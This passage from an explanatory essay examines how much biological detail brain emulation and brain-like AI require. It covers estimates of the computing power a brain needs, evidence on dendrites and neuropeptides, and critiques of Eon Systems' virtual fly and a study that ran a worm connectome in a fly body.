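Critics have long said that machines need far more experience than animals do. This is still true of one kind of learning, but it is now doubtful for learning within a game. On 96 percent of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested. Someone who watched only the games would conclude that the model learned faster than people.

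The comparison changes if one counts earlier training. A person who read 250 words a minute, day and night, for 80 years would get through about 10 billion words, while developers train large language models on trillions. Hundreds of millions of years of evolution could count as training for people too, but the human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, so it holds less than a gigabyte. Evolution could have passed on some instincts and a very good way of learning, but not anything like the contents of a library.

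Whether this inefficiency matters depends on the job. Kokotajlo compares it to the fuel consumption of aeroplanes, which would be fatal in a bird. He also sets out a stronger version of the objection, without endorsing it. Data on driving trucks is plentiful, but data on running a particular company is scarce, and a slow learner in charge of one would make expensive mistakes and find its lessons out of date by the time it had learned them. The ARC-AGI-3 results partly answer this by showing that a model can learn quickly after one very expensive round of training, although the games are small and self-contained, unlike a company.

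Continual learning is a related gap. Musser (2024), in *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*, complained that language models lack the capacity for open-ended learning after training. Developers have since found ways around this, such as letting a model keep notes and condense its history. The parameters usually stay fixed during use, so anything the model learns on a job is stored only in those records and is lost if they are deleted, whereas a mouse's synapses change as it explores. If developers instead keep adjusting the parameters on new material, the network tends to lose some of what it learned before unless they mix in old material. The difference between the two harnesses suggests that good records can replace much of what a changing brain provides over the length of a game, but it is much weaker evidence about a year in a job.

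Robots have improved as well. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 had sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate. A live factory is a harder test than a laboratory demonstration. Still, at that rate a robot would complete a job of ten such steps only about two times in three, if the failures were independent. Sorting parts is also a narrow task in a place arranged to suit machines, whereas a squirrel faces a new distance and a new branch at every jump, and one bad mistake can kill it. Of the three abilities, physical skill is where these results fall furthest short of the animal standard.

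### What engineers have taken from neuroscience

Some of the most successful methods in functional machine learning began with ideas borrowed from the brain, but they used surprisingly little biological detail.

| Method | Where the idea came from | What engineers kept | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable weights | Hebb's account of learning | One number per connection | Chemistry, timing of spikes |
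| Convolutional networks | Recordings from the visual cortex of cats | Local detectors arranged in layers | Spikes, cell types, most feedback |
| Temporal-difference learning | Experiments on animal learning | A rule for correcting predictions | Neurons altogether |
| Experience replay | Replay of recent events in the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory | Storing experiences and learning from them again | The circuit that does it |

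David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that cells early in a cat's visual cortex respond to simple features, such as lines, in one small part of the view, and that later cells respond to more complex patterns. A convolutional network is organized in a similar way. One layer applies a small detector across the whole image to find simple features, and the next detects combinations of those features. For an image of 100 by 100 points, connecting every point to every unit in a layer of the same size would take 100 million weights, whereas a detector five points square needs 25. Part of this reduction comes from using the same weights at every position, which is easy for a computer but which a brain has no obvious way to do. So engineers improved the method by departing from biology as well as by following it. Zador and colleagues note that several decades passed between the discovery in cats and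 the use of such networks in modern machine learning, and they blame the shortage of people trained in both neuroscience and AI.

Temporal-difference learning came from the study of behaviour. The learner keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of how much reward it can expect from each situation $s$, and after every step it calculates an error

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

in which $r_{t+1}$ is the reward it has just received and $\gamma$, a number of at most 1, makes distant rewards count for less. It then moves $V(s_t)$ a little way in the direction of the error. Imagine a monkey that hears a tone and gets some juice a moment later. At first the juice is a surprise and the error is positive. After many repetitions the tone predicts the juice, so the positive error occurs at the tone and the juice itself produces none. If the juice fails to come, the error is negative. Sutton published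 the method in 1988. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and others found that dopamine neurons in monkeys change their firing in much this way. Here the engineers had the algorithm before the neuroscientists had the neurons.

Lists of ideas that AI has borrowed from the brain tend to credit neuroscience with too much. The Transmitter includes dropout, in which developers switch off random units during training, and links it to the unreliability of real synapses, but dropout's inventors compared it to sexual reproduction. *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (Čevora, 2019) argues that where artificial networks resemble biological systems, they do so because of design decisions, not because their mechanisms are inherently similar. Backpropagation, which all the large networks depend on, did not come directly from neuroscience, as Quanta Magazine notes.

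Attention is the most awkward case for people who expect neuroscience to drive AI. In their 2022 paper, Zador and colleagues called attention-based networks loosely inspired by the brain. But in Middlebrooks's *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* (2024), Zador said that transformers bear very little resemblance to anything he expects to find in the brain and are almost a counter-example to his field's successes.

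### Learning like a brain without the wiring

Some researchers want to continue this kind of borrowing deliberately. They think machine learning still needs something from the way the brain learns, but they don't want to copy an adult brain's connections.

Demis Hassabis trained as a neuroscientist before he co-founded DeepMind. In 2017, he and three colleagues argued that engineers should look to the brain for algorithms and general designs, but treat biological plausibility as a guide, not a requirement. DeepMind's program for playing Atari games had already used experience replay. It stored its recent moves and learned from them repeatedly in random order, so it learned more from each one.

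In 2016, Adam Marblestone, one of Zador's co-authors, made a more specific proposal with Greg Wayne and Konrad Körding. They suggested that the brain, like an artificial network, learns by reducing errors, but that different areas reduce different errors and that these errors change as the animal grows up. An infant might start with a crude built-in tendency to look at anything face-like, which then supplies the examples for learning to tell people apart. If they are right, an engineer would want to know the brain's training goals and the order in which they become active, a far shorter list than a connectome.

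Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks that more than 90 percent of the brain by volume, including the cortex, starts life with little useful content and learns by fairly general methods. In his account, the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives and reactions that steer the learning. If he is right, most of the wiring in an adult's cortex records what that person happened to learn, and a new system could learn its own version. Engineers would need the learning method and enough of the drives to point it in a useful direction.

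The size of the genome supports this view. The genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, too little to list 100 trillion synapses one by one, so it must contain rules for growing and adjusting them. Those rules may not be simple, because they operate through living cells, and a short instruction can have complicated effects when complicated machinery carries it out. The learning rule might work only with certain branching dendrites or chemical signals, in which case researchers would have to copy some of those as well.

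The middle position offers concrete suggestions. Zador and colleagues suggest that robots might benefit from partial autonomy, in which low-level circuits keep a movement going without instructions from above, and from turning slow, planned movements into fast reflexes through practice. They also want to know how the brain's recurrent circuits assign credit for a result to much earlier events, which machine learning still does inefficiently. Srikanth Ramaswamy's group at Newcastle University reported in 2024 that artificial networks learned better when their units fired at different rates, and has since proposed imitating neuromodulators to help networks learn continually. Ramaswamy told Quanta Magazine that researchers have to find a "sweet spot", because every added detail uses computing power and energy.

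These proposals target the right weaknesses. Brains are good at learning from less data and at continuing to learn, which current systems do poorly or by workaround. But nobody has yet worked out the cortex's learning rule, and the history of transformers shows that engineers may solve a problem first by some other route. A convincing demonstration would show that a learning rule from neuroscience still outperforms a standard method in a large network, given the same data and training compute. Ramaswamy's first results were preliminary, and methods that help small networks often stop helping when training compute increases, as Sutton would predict.

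## How much biological detail intelligence needs

The amount of biological detail needed depends on what one wants to reproduce, so people who want to copy the brain and people who want to ignore it are often arguing about different questions. A digital copy of a particular surgeon, with her memories and habits, would probably need the state of her own synapses, because much of what she has learned lies there. A system that only has to plan operations as well as she does may have nothing in common with her brain. The roadmap's "species generic" emulation falls between the two, since it needs the brain's general plan and learning rules but not any particular person's memories.

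The goals also require different evidence. A single working machine can show that an ability does not require some biological detail. If an artificial network without dendrites translates Finnish, translating Finnish does not require dendrites. Showing that a copy of a particular brain can do without them is much harder, because researchers would have to compare the copy with the original in many situations and check what each learns afterwards. Most evidence that detail matters comes from attempts to reproduce neurons or nervous systems, while much of the evidence that it doesn't comes from machines that perform tasks, so both conclusions can be right.

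### Estimates of the computing power

The two goals lead to very different estimates of how much computing power a machine would need. These estimates give the FLOP/s needed to run a finished system in real time, so they are separate from both senses of "scale", simulation size and training compute.

Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the number of things a computer has to track by the operations needed to update each one and by the number of updates per second. For a network of simple spiking neurons, their factors are

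$$10^{15} \text{ synapses} \times 10 \text{ FLOP} \times 1{,}000 \text{ updates per second} = 10^{19} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

though their own table gives 10^18, so these figures are clearly rough. They repeated the calculation at other levels of detail:

| Level | What the computer tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^13 connections between groups | 10^15 | 50 |
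| Spiking neurons | 10^15 synapses | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| Electrical detail | 10 variables in each of 10^15 compartments | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| Cell chemistry | 100 chemicals in each of 10^16 compartments | 10^25 | 1 million |
| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |

Most participants in a 2007 workshop on whole brain emulation favoured levels of detail ranging from spiking neurons to cell chemistry. The computing power needed to simulate a brain at those levels ranges from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s, a factor of ten million.

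Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing power needed to run a model near the lower end of that range. Each neuron in the model has five compartments with Hodgkin–Huxley ion channels, and each synapse becomes briefly stronger or weaker with use. Running the model in real time takes about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and the synapses account for about 98 percent of this. That is roughly 140,000 operations per second for each of the 100 trillion synapses.

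Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, wanted to know how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task that a brain can do, given the right software. He wrote the study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. His main method starts from the signals that cells send one another. A chemical reaction inside a neuron can affect what a person does only if it changes what that neuron sends out, so a model that gets the signals right can summarise the reaction or leave it out. The cost of passing spikes through synapses is then

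$$(10^{14} \text{ to } 10^{15} \text{ synapses}) \times (0.1 \text{ to } 1 \text{ spikes per second}) \times (1 \text{ to } 100 \text{ FLOP}) = 10^{13} \text{ to } 10^{17} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

One operation per spike is enough if the spike only adds a fixed amount to the receiving cell's voltage. The figure of 100 allows for complications, such as the rise and fall in ion flow after each spike. The low firing-rate estimates are based partly on an energy calculation by Peter Lennie, who found that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

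The model must also compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith put this at about 10^15 FLOP/s with Izhikevich's model neuron and 10^17 with Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, which he considers more detailed than necessary. Learning might double the total if the brain uses a method that takes about as much computation as backpropagation. New synapses grow so rarely that even a large calculation for each one would add little. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, with less than a 10 percent chance that the task requires more than 10^21. He warned that he is not a neuroscientist and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

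His 10^15 is not an estimate of the minimum. He compares the method to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough but not how few a clever builder could use.

Much of the gap between the 2008 and 2020 estimates comes from how often they count synapse updates, not from how much biological detail they include. Sandberg and Bostrom update every synapse 1,000 times a second, whether or not a spike arrives. Carlsmith counts operations only when a spike arrives, which he thinks happens at most about once a second on average. For the same simple neurons and the same 10^15 synapses, this alone changes the computation required by a factor of 1,000. The same saving would reduce the 2025 figure, because a synapse of that kind returns to its resting state along a known curve, so a program can skip it between spikes and calculate its current state when the next spike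 arrives.

Physics puts a rough upper limit on how much the brain can compute. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. From this, Anders Sandberg calculated in 2016 that the brain's 20 watts allow about 2 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second. Simulating the cell's chemistry at 10^25 FLOP/s would take about 500 times as many operations, so most of the arithmetic would go into describing molecules rather than into whatever the brain is computing. Carlsmith does not think the argument is airtight, partly because it has to convert erased bits into FLOP, but he thinks matching the brain's abilities is unlikely to require more than the limit.

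### What the estimates mean in chips

Nvidia's H100, a chip designed for AI, can do about 67 trillion ordinary operations on decimal numbers per second. Dividing by that figure gives

$$\frac{10^{15}}{6.7 \times 10^{13}} \approx 15 \text{ chips}, \qquad \frac{1.4 \times 10^{19}}{6.7 \times 10^{13}} \approx 209{,}000 \text{ chips}$$

By Carlsmith's estimate, matching a brain's abilities would take fifteen chips, which fit in two servers. Running the 2025 multi-compartment model would take 209,000, enough to fill a very large data centre. A computation needing 10^25 FLOP/s would take about 150 billion.

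The division ignores memory, and including it changes the first answer most. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 15 of them hold 1.2 terabytes. Storing one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses would take 100 terabytes, or 1,250 chips. A system with the same abilities might not need 100 trillion stored numbers, but 15 chips would be enough only if it needed far fewer.

The example also assumes the chips are always fully used. The CerebroSim run sustained only about 1 percent of its computer's peak speed, and at that rate the example would need 1,500 chips instead of 15. On the other hand, the H100 has special circuits that multiply tables of numbers at around 15 times the speed assumed here. Language models can use these circuits, but simulations of spiking neurons mostly can't. The example also leaves out the resources needed to find the right software, including any training compute.

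### Evidence that the detail matters

In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) tested how large an artificial network has to be to imitate one neuron. They fed random synaptic inputs to a detailed computer model of a large cell from rat cortex and trained networks to predict its output to the millisecond. Networks needed five to eight layers to do this well.

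Most of the difficulty came from one kind of channel, the NMDA receptor. It lets ions through only if a neurotransmitter has reached it and the voltage nearby has risen, so the effect of one input depends on recent activity at neighbouring inputs. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model neuron, a network with only one layer between input and output was enough.

Carlsmith used a 2020 draft of the work to calculate that the network imitating a neuron needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Imitating 100 billion neurons this way would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, two million times his best guess for the whole brain.

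That total is probably too high if the goal is only to reproduce the brain's abilities. Beniaguev and colleagues expected that a smaller network might be enough. An early version of their paper also reported that the network ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed model it copied, which shows that a modeller can leave out a great deal. Predicting something can also take more computation than the thing itself performs. Meteorologists need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, for example, though the hurricane could not be used as one. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested a fairer test: teach a living neuron a task that suits a network of this size, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence that single neurons do complicated work.

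The amount of detail needed also depends on the accuracy required. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues used a two-layer network to predict the firing rate of a detailed model neuron, without trying to predict each spike to the millisecond. The network accounted for 94 percent of the variation in firing rate, compared with 82 percent for a single layer. Neuroscientists still disagree about when the brain depends on exact spike times and when the rate is enough, and the answer may differ between brain regions.

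Recordings from rats give another reason to think dendrites matter. In a 2017 study, Jason Moore and colleagues found that dendrites produced spikes about five times as often as cell bodies during sleep, and ten times as often while the animals explored. Spikes use a lot of energy, so animals would probably not have evolved to produce so many if the spikes did nothing.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, stimulated the worm's neurons with light and found chemical signals that bypass the wiring, a different kind of missing detail. When the researchers repeated the tests in mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally, some responses disappeared. Some signals took effect in less than a second, so a modeller can't dismiss them as a slow background influence. The table of measured signals also predicted the worm's spontaneous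 activity better than the wiring did.

Neuropeptide signalling is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to copy a nervous system from a connectome alone, because it is hard to measure which cells release which neuropeptides and which cells respond. The copy would not necessarily need a much faster computer. A worm's 302 neurons form about 91,000 ordered pairs, and any computer can store a second table of connections for them. In a human brain, the measurements could take many years of laboratory work, but simulating the signals might add little to the FLOP/s required, as Carlsmith expects of signals beyond ordinary spikes and synapses.

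### Learning over hours and days

Plasticity is the largest missing part of existing brain models. Researchers have good equations for how a neuron responds to an input over the next few milliseconds, but they know much less about how a day's experience changes its synapses.

Researchers can reliably produce spike-timing-dependent plasticity in slices of brain tissue, where they choose when each neuron fires. Direct evidence for it in living brains is limited, and synaptic changes there also depend on neuromodulators, the cell's genes and probably the surrounding non-neuronal cells, called glia. A rule fitted to a few minutes of regular stimulation in a dish may therefore be wrong for an animal that moves, eats and sleeps.

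The measurements that would settle this are hard to make. Electron microscopy captures each synapse only once, but light microscopes can follow the same dendrites in a living mouse for months. In one such study, mice lost 3 to 5 percent of their dendritic spines (the small bumps where many synapses sit) in two weeks and grew about as many new ones. But a modeller also needs to know what signals each synapse received during that time, how its strength changed, and which molecules were present. Nobody can record all of this for a whole circuit over several days.

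Small errors in a learning rule can compound. If a model strengthened its synapses by an extra 0.1 percent every hour, after six weeks they would be about 2.7 times their correct strength, unless another process in the model pulled them back. Real neurons have such processes, but a model would need measured rules for those too. A model with fixed synapses avoids the problem, but it might behave plausibly only for seconds or minutes.

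Computing power is not the main obstacle here either. Carlsmith lists a synapse model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi, in which several linked variables change at different speeds so that new memories do not simply overwrite old ones. He guesses that using this model would multiply the computation a simple network needs by 2 to 30. Konrad Körding suggested to him that the brain might also learn by adjusting its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses. Modeling that would take even more computation. Nobody knows which of these proposals is right, if any.

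If someone copied a surgeon's brain but gave it the wrong learning rule, the copy would slowly become a different person. An engineer who only wants a system that can learn surgery can use backpropagation, whether or not the brain does anything similar.

### What a model can leave out

Simple neuron models predict the behavior of real neurons surprisingly well. In one experiment that Carlsmith cites, researchers injected a fluctuating current into living neurons and tried to predict each spike. An integrate-and-fire model with a threshold that moves after each spike predicted about 60 percent of the spikes of a pyramidal cell, the main excitatory type in the cortex, and 82 percent of those of an inhibitory cell. These scores are better than they look, because a real neuron does not respond exactly the same way twice. In the retina, a simple model's predictions correlated about 80 percent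 with the real response to a film, while repeated responses to the same film correlated 85 to 90 percent with one another.

However, the test on the two cells put current directly into the cell body, so it bypassed whatever the dendrites do. Researchers also mostly publish successes, and Stephen Larson, who worked on OpenWorm, warned Carlsmith that simple models may have succeeded only in the cases that suit them.

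Even if dendrites matter, including them may not be very expensive. Imagine a point neuron that adds 1,000 inputs, at one operation each, and then decides whether to fire, which takes ten more. The total is 1,010 operations. Now divide the inputs among ten branches, each of which makes a similar decision before passing its result to the cell body. With ten additions at the cell body, the total is

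$$1{,}000 + (10 \times 10) + 10 + 10 = 1{,}120$$

which is only 11 percent more. The tree shape of a dendrite limits how many such decisions there can be. But the argument is weaker than it looks for a model that does arithmetic only when spikes arrive. If spikes are rare and the program still has to update 100 branches every millisecond, the branches could make the model about 100 times more expensive.

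Nervous systems also tolerate a lot of variation in their parts. About 30 neurons in a crab's stomach produce the rhythms that move the stomach's muscles. Astrid Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit and found that very different combinations of synapses and cell properties gave nearly the same rhythm. A modeller who wants the rhythm therefore doesn't need the exact values from one crab. Eve Marder, who has studied this circuit for decades, told Carlsmith that the biological machinery also lets the circuit change smoothly between modes, which most computer models fail to do. Testing only the steady rhythm therefore isn't enough to show that the machinery is unnecessary.

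People can function without whole regions of the brain. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one half of a child's cortex to stop severe epilepsy, and many of these children go on to walk, talk and attend school. In 2014, doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who had no cerebellum, the structure that normally holds about four fifths of the brain's neurons. She could walk and speak, though her gait was unsteady and her speech slurred. These cases make it hard to believe that thinking depends on the exact state of every neuron.

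But a brain that tolerates missing neurons may not tolerate neurons that behave wrongly. An anaesthetic leaves every neuron in place but changes how some of their channels behave, and the patient is unconscious within a minute. Someone building an emulation may be able to leave out millions of neurons and still have to get the rules for the rest right. An artificial network has more room for error because training adapts it to whatever rules its developers chose, whereas the patient's brain had no chance to adapt to the anaesthetic.

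Artificial neural networks are the best evidence that cognitive abilities need little biological detail. Their units add up weighted inputs and apply a simple function, which developers can often replace with another without losing much performance. Networks of these units now write programs and solve unfamiliar puzzle games, so those abilities do not require ion channels, neuropeptides or spikes. The argument doesn't cover abilities that these systems still lack, though missing biological detail may not be the reason they lack them.

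Carlsmith noticed that experts' views often depended on where they started. Some started with simple models that had worked and wanted proof that anything more was necessary, while others started with the full complexity of the cell and wanted proof that they could leave something out. Neither proof exists for the whole brain, so both groups could keep their opinions. The simple starting point now has much better support if the goal is to reproduce the brain's abilities. But Randi's results make it risky to assume that the wiring diagram contains everything important for copying a nervous system.

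### How far a connectome fixes activity

The fly models of Shiu's and Lappalainen's teams predicted some real activity from wiring and very simple neurons. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, investigated when such predictions should work in general. They used pairs of simulated networks, in which a "teacher" stands for a real nervous system and a "student" stands for a model of it. The student has exactly the same connections as the teacher but is built without information about the properties of the teacher's cells and synapses, such as how strongly a cell responds to its input. A modeller who has a connectome and little else is in roughly the same position.

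A network's wiring often did little to determine its activity. Two networks with identical connections could behave quite differently if their cells had different properties. In a recurrent network, each cell's output eventually returns to it through other cells, so small differences can build up.

The researchers then trained the student to reproduce the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons. With enough of these recordings, the student's other neurons also began to behave like the teacher's, although the training data did not include their activity. The number of recordings needed depends mainly on how many independent patterns the activity contains, and much less on the number of neurons. If the activity of 1,000 neurons consists of mixtures of ten patterns, a few dozen recordings might be enough. A student without the connectome could match those few dozen neurons perfectly and still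 fail to reproduce the rest. The theory can also help experimenters choose which neurons to record.

This is encouraging for modelling a mouse brain, where researchers can record only some of the neurons. It also suggests that a modeller does not need the correct value of every property of every cell, since many combinations produce the same patterns. But the student network is given the complete wiring of a network made of the same kind of units as its own. A worm model that leaves out neuropeptides has an incomplete map, so it may fit the recorded neurons well but predict the others poorly. The number of patterns could also grow when an animal does something new, so recordings of a mouse in a bare box may not be enough to predict its neural activity in a field.

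### An experiment that would settle which details matter

More data alone will not settle how much biological detail intelligence needs. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Körding applied standard methods from neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, in which they could observe and alter every part. The methods revealed patterns but did not explain how the chip processed information. Researchers need an experiment in which leaving out a biological detail produces a falsifiable prediction.

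To find out how much detail is needed, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested building a model at the highest possible resolution and simplifying it until the differences become noticeable. Zanichelli and colleagues would start in small animals for the same reason. The worm is the best place to begin because it has so few neurons that researchers could realistically stimulate nearly all of them one at a time. It can also learn smells, so the experiment could include plasticity.

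Researchers would record from nearly all the neurons in many worms while stimulating each neuron in turn. They would then teach the worms to associate a certain smell with food, and repeat the measurements an hour and a day later. Afterwards they would map the wiring and the main neuropeptides and receptors in the same animals. They would use part of the data to build the most detailed model they could and a series of simpler ones. One simpler model would have no neuropeptides, another would have point neurons, another would have fixed synapses, and another would use the average wiring of all the worms instead of each worm's own.

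The researchers would have to refit every version after removing something. Otherwise a simple model could fail only because its remaining parameters suited the detailed one. They would then test all the versions on stimulations held out of the fitting, and on a second smell the worms had since learned. The new stimulations matter because, as Lappalainen's team found in the fly, a network can perform a task almost equally well with the wrong mechanism.

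How closely a model must match a worm would depend on the goal. A model of one particular worm should differ from it no more than that worm's own results vary when researchers repeat the same test. A model of a typical worm can differ from a real worm by as much as real worms differ from each other. Someone who wants only the worm's abilities could ignore the neurons and check whether the model finds food and learns a smell as quickly as the worm does.

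Suppose the version without neuropeptides predicts the worm's response in the first second after each stimulation as well as the full model does, but makes the wrong choice between two smells the next day. Anyone copying a worm would then have to map its neuropeptides. An engineer would learn only that the circuit uses some slow signal to store what the worm has learned, and could try to replace that signal with something simpler.

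## Whether lifelike behaviour shows that a brain model is right

Passing the embodied Turing test would show that an artificial mouse can behave like a real one, but not that it works the way a mouse's brain does. Many different mechanisms can produce the same movements, and modern training methods are good at finding such mechanisms.

How far lifelike behaviour supports a brain model depends on how often a wrong model would behave just as well. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

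$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{behaviour})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{behaviour})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Suppose someone thinks a fly model has a 50 percent chance of being right, and that 95 percent of right models would walk convincingly. If only 5 percent of wrong models would, seeing this one walk should raise that person's confidence to 95 percent. If 90 percent of wrong models would, confidence should rise only to about 51 percent. These numbers are invented, but two projects from 2026 suggest that a walking fly is closer to the second case.

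### Eon's fly

In early March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon Systems, posted a video of a simulated fly that follows invisible taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to clean off virtual dust, then walks on and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company claimed to have connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. A couple of days later Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, according to *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, a criticism from the Carboncopies Foundation, which itself promotes brain emulation. The posts got millions of views.

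On 10 March Eon Systems published a much more careful technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The fly's brain is the Shiu team's network of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Its body is NeuroMechFly, an existing 87-joint model based on an X-ray scan of a real fly, and it moves in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Eon's contribution was to connect brain and body in a closed loop.

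When the simulated fly's leg or proboscis touches sugar, the software activates the sugar-sensing neurons in the brain model. Virtual dust activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae. The activity spreads through the network to other neurons, and the software reads a few of them. Most of these are descending neurons, which in a real fly carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord.

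| Neurons the software reads | What they control |
|---|---|
| DNa01 and DNa02 | Turning |
| oDN1 | Forward speed |
| Antennal descending neurons | Grooming |
| MN9, a motor neuron | Feeding |

Experiments on living flies had linked these cells to these behaviours. But nobody has measured exactly how much a given firing rate turns the body or speeds it up, so Eon chose those numbers by hand. A real fly also has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which work in groups.

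The brain model in effect sends commands such as "go faster" or "turn left" to separate controllers, which calculate how the leg joints should move. These controllers had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. Eon Systems compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. The simplification is reasonable for predicting where the fly will go, but the realistic walking comes from the controllers, so it is no evidence that the brain model is right.

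The brain model and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. In between, the model uses old sensory input and the body follows old commands. This may be enough for walking, since the controllers handle individual steps. A flying fly beats its wings about 200 times a second, so it would complete about three beats between exchanges. Eon acknowledges that the interval may be too long for some behaviours.

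Vision comes from a second brain model, the one Lappalainen's team trained to detect motion. The software passes this model's activity to the matching neurons in the main network, but Eon calls the input "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little effect on what the fly does. Carboncopies Foundation points out that the flashing neurons shown beside the fly in the video belong to this visual model. They mostly weren't making the fly walk, though viewers would naturally assume they were.

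Eon itself lists many limits. The model largely leaves out learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. It covers only a few behaviours, and Eon had not yet connected the escape response to the body. The company also says that its results do not prove that wiring alone is enough to reproduce everything a fly does, and it describes the fly as a platform for research and demonstration. A model missing this much seems hard to call an "upload". The Decoder noted that Eon had released code for the brain model, which Shiu's team had already published, but not for its connection to the body, so outsiders could not check the new part of the work at the time.

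Carboncopies' main complaint is that the body hides the brain model's mistakes. If the controllers turn any command into a realistic step, even random commands could make the body move like a fly. The scene may also be so simple that the fly has only one sensible thing to do at each moment.

This criticism is right about the legs but probably too strong about feeding. Whether the virtual fly eats probably depends on the real wiring, as the Shiu team's shuffling test suggests. But that test didn't need a virtual body, and the video adds little evidence. Eon could answer much of the criticism by running the same scene with shuffled connections and publishing the results.

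### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In August 2026, Brunton, Abe and colleagues at the University of Washington showed in *The digital sphinx* that realistic walking is weak evidence that a brain model is right. They connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body.

The brain was the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*. The researchers set the strength and sign of each connection much as Shiu's team had for the fly, but they let the neurons' activity vary smoothly instead of using spikes. The body was another published fly model, with 42 actuators to move its six legs and 148 sensors to report its posture and movement. The researchers mixed the sensor readings at random and sent them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of what those neurons do. A neuron that detects smells in a worm might have received the angle of a fly's leg.

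An artificial neural network, the decoder, then converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. In simplified form, the whole system is

$$h_{t+1} = F(h_t, P s_t), \qquad a_t = D_\theta(m_t)$$

where $s_t$ stands for the sensor readings and $P$ for the random mixing. The worm's neurons have activity $h_t$, which the rule $F$ updates using the connectome. The decoder $D_\theta$ takes the activity of the motor neurons, $m_t$, and produces the leg commands $a_t$. The researchers kept $F$ and $P$ fixed and changed only $\theta$, the decoder's parameters, using reinforcement learning to make the legs move like those of real walking flies.

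The model walked with very realistic joint angles and leg coordination. But worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons to control its legs than a worm has neurons in total. The moving legs even drove the simulated worm neurons into a regular rhythm. Brunton and colleagues concluded that the model is biologically meaningless and that "behavioral fidelity is achievable without biological fidelity".

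The decoder did all the learning, so the team thinks a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's. Engineers already use random networks this way in reservoir computing, where they leave the network untrained and train only the part that reads its activity. An input spreads through the network and leaves brief traces in many units, which the trained part can often combine usefully. In the sphinx, the angle and speed of each leg already show roughly how far it is through its step. The worm network may only have had to pass on this information in scrambled form.

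However, the researchers did not try a random network. In the reviews that eLife published with the paper, one reviewer asked for this comparison, along with a shuffled connectome and other simple systems in place of the worm's brain. Another pointed out that worms crawl by making rhythmic waves, so the connectome might have supplied a rhythm that was useful for walking. A third argued that for this reason the model might not be entirely meaningless, and also suspected that the worm's brain would be harder to train for something like visual navigation.

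These reservations limit what the sphinx shows, but its main result still holds. Even if the worm's rhythm did help, the model is still wrong about how a fly walks. The doubt about navigation matters more, because the experiment covers one repetitive movement. We can't infer from it how easily a wrong brain model could imitate an animal that has to remember a place or choose between two risks.

The sphinx also differs from Eon's fly. Eon used the wiring of the right species, activated the appropriate sensory neurons, and chose the link to the body by hand instead of training a decoder. Eon had disclosed so little about its methods, a reviewer observed, that the researchers had to design their own target. Their experiment therefore shows that good walking is a poor reason to think Eon's brain model is right, but it doesn't show that the model is wrong.

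The same reviewer said that the warning also applies to academic models. Their builders sometimes defend reinforcement learning as a stand-in for the way a growing animal tunes its nervous system. That may be reasonable if the trained part corresponds to something that changes during development, but the sphinx's decoder corresponds to nothing in either animal.

### Behaving models that did predict biology

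Training a model to imitate an animal can still teach us something about the animal's brain. In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) trained an artificial network to move the body of a realistic virtual rat by imitating freely moving rats. The method is closely related to the sphinx's. *MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the software that Brunton's team used for training, and its authors include people from both teams.

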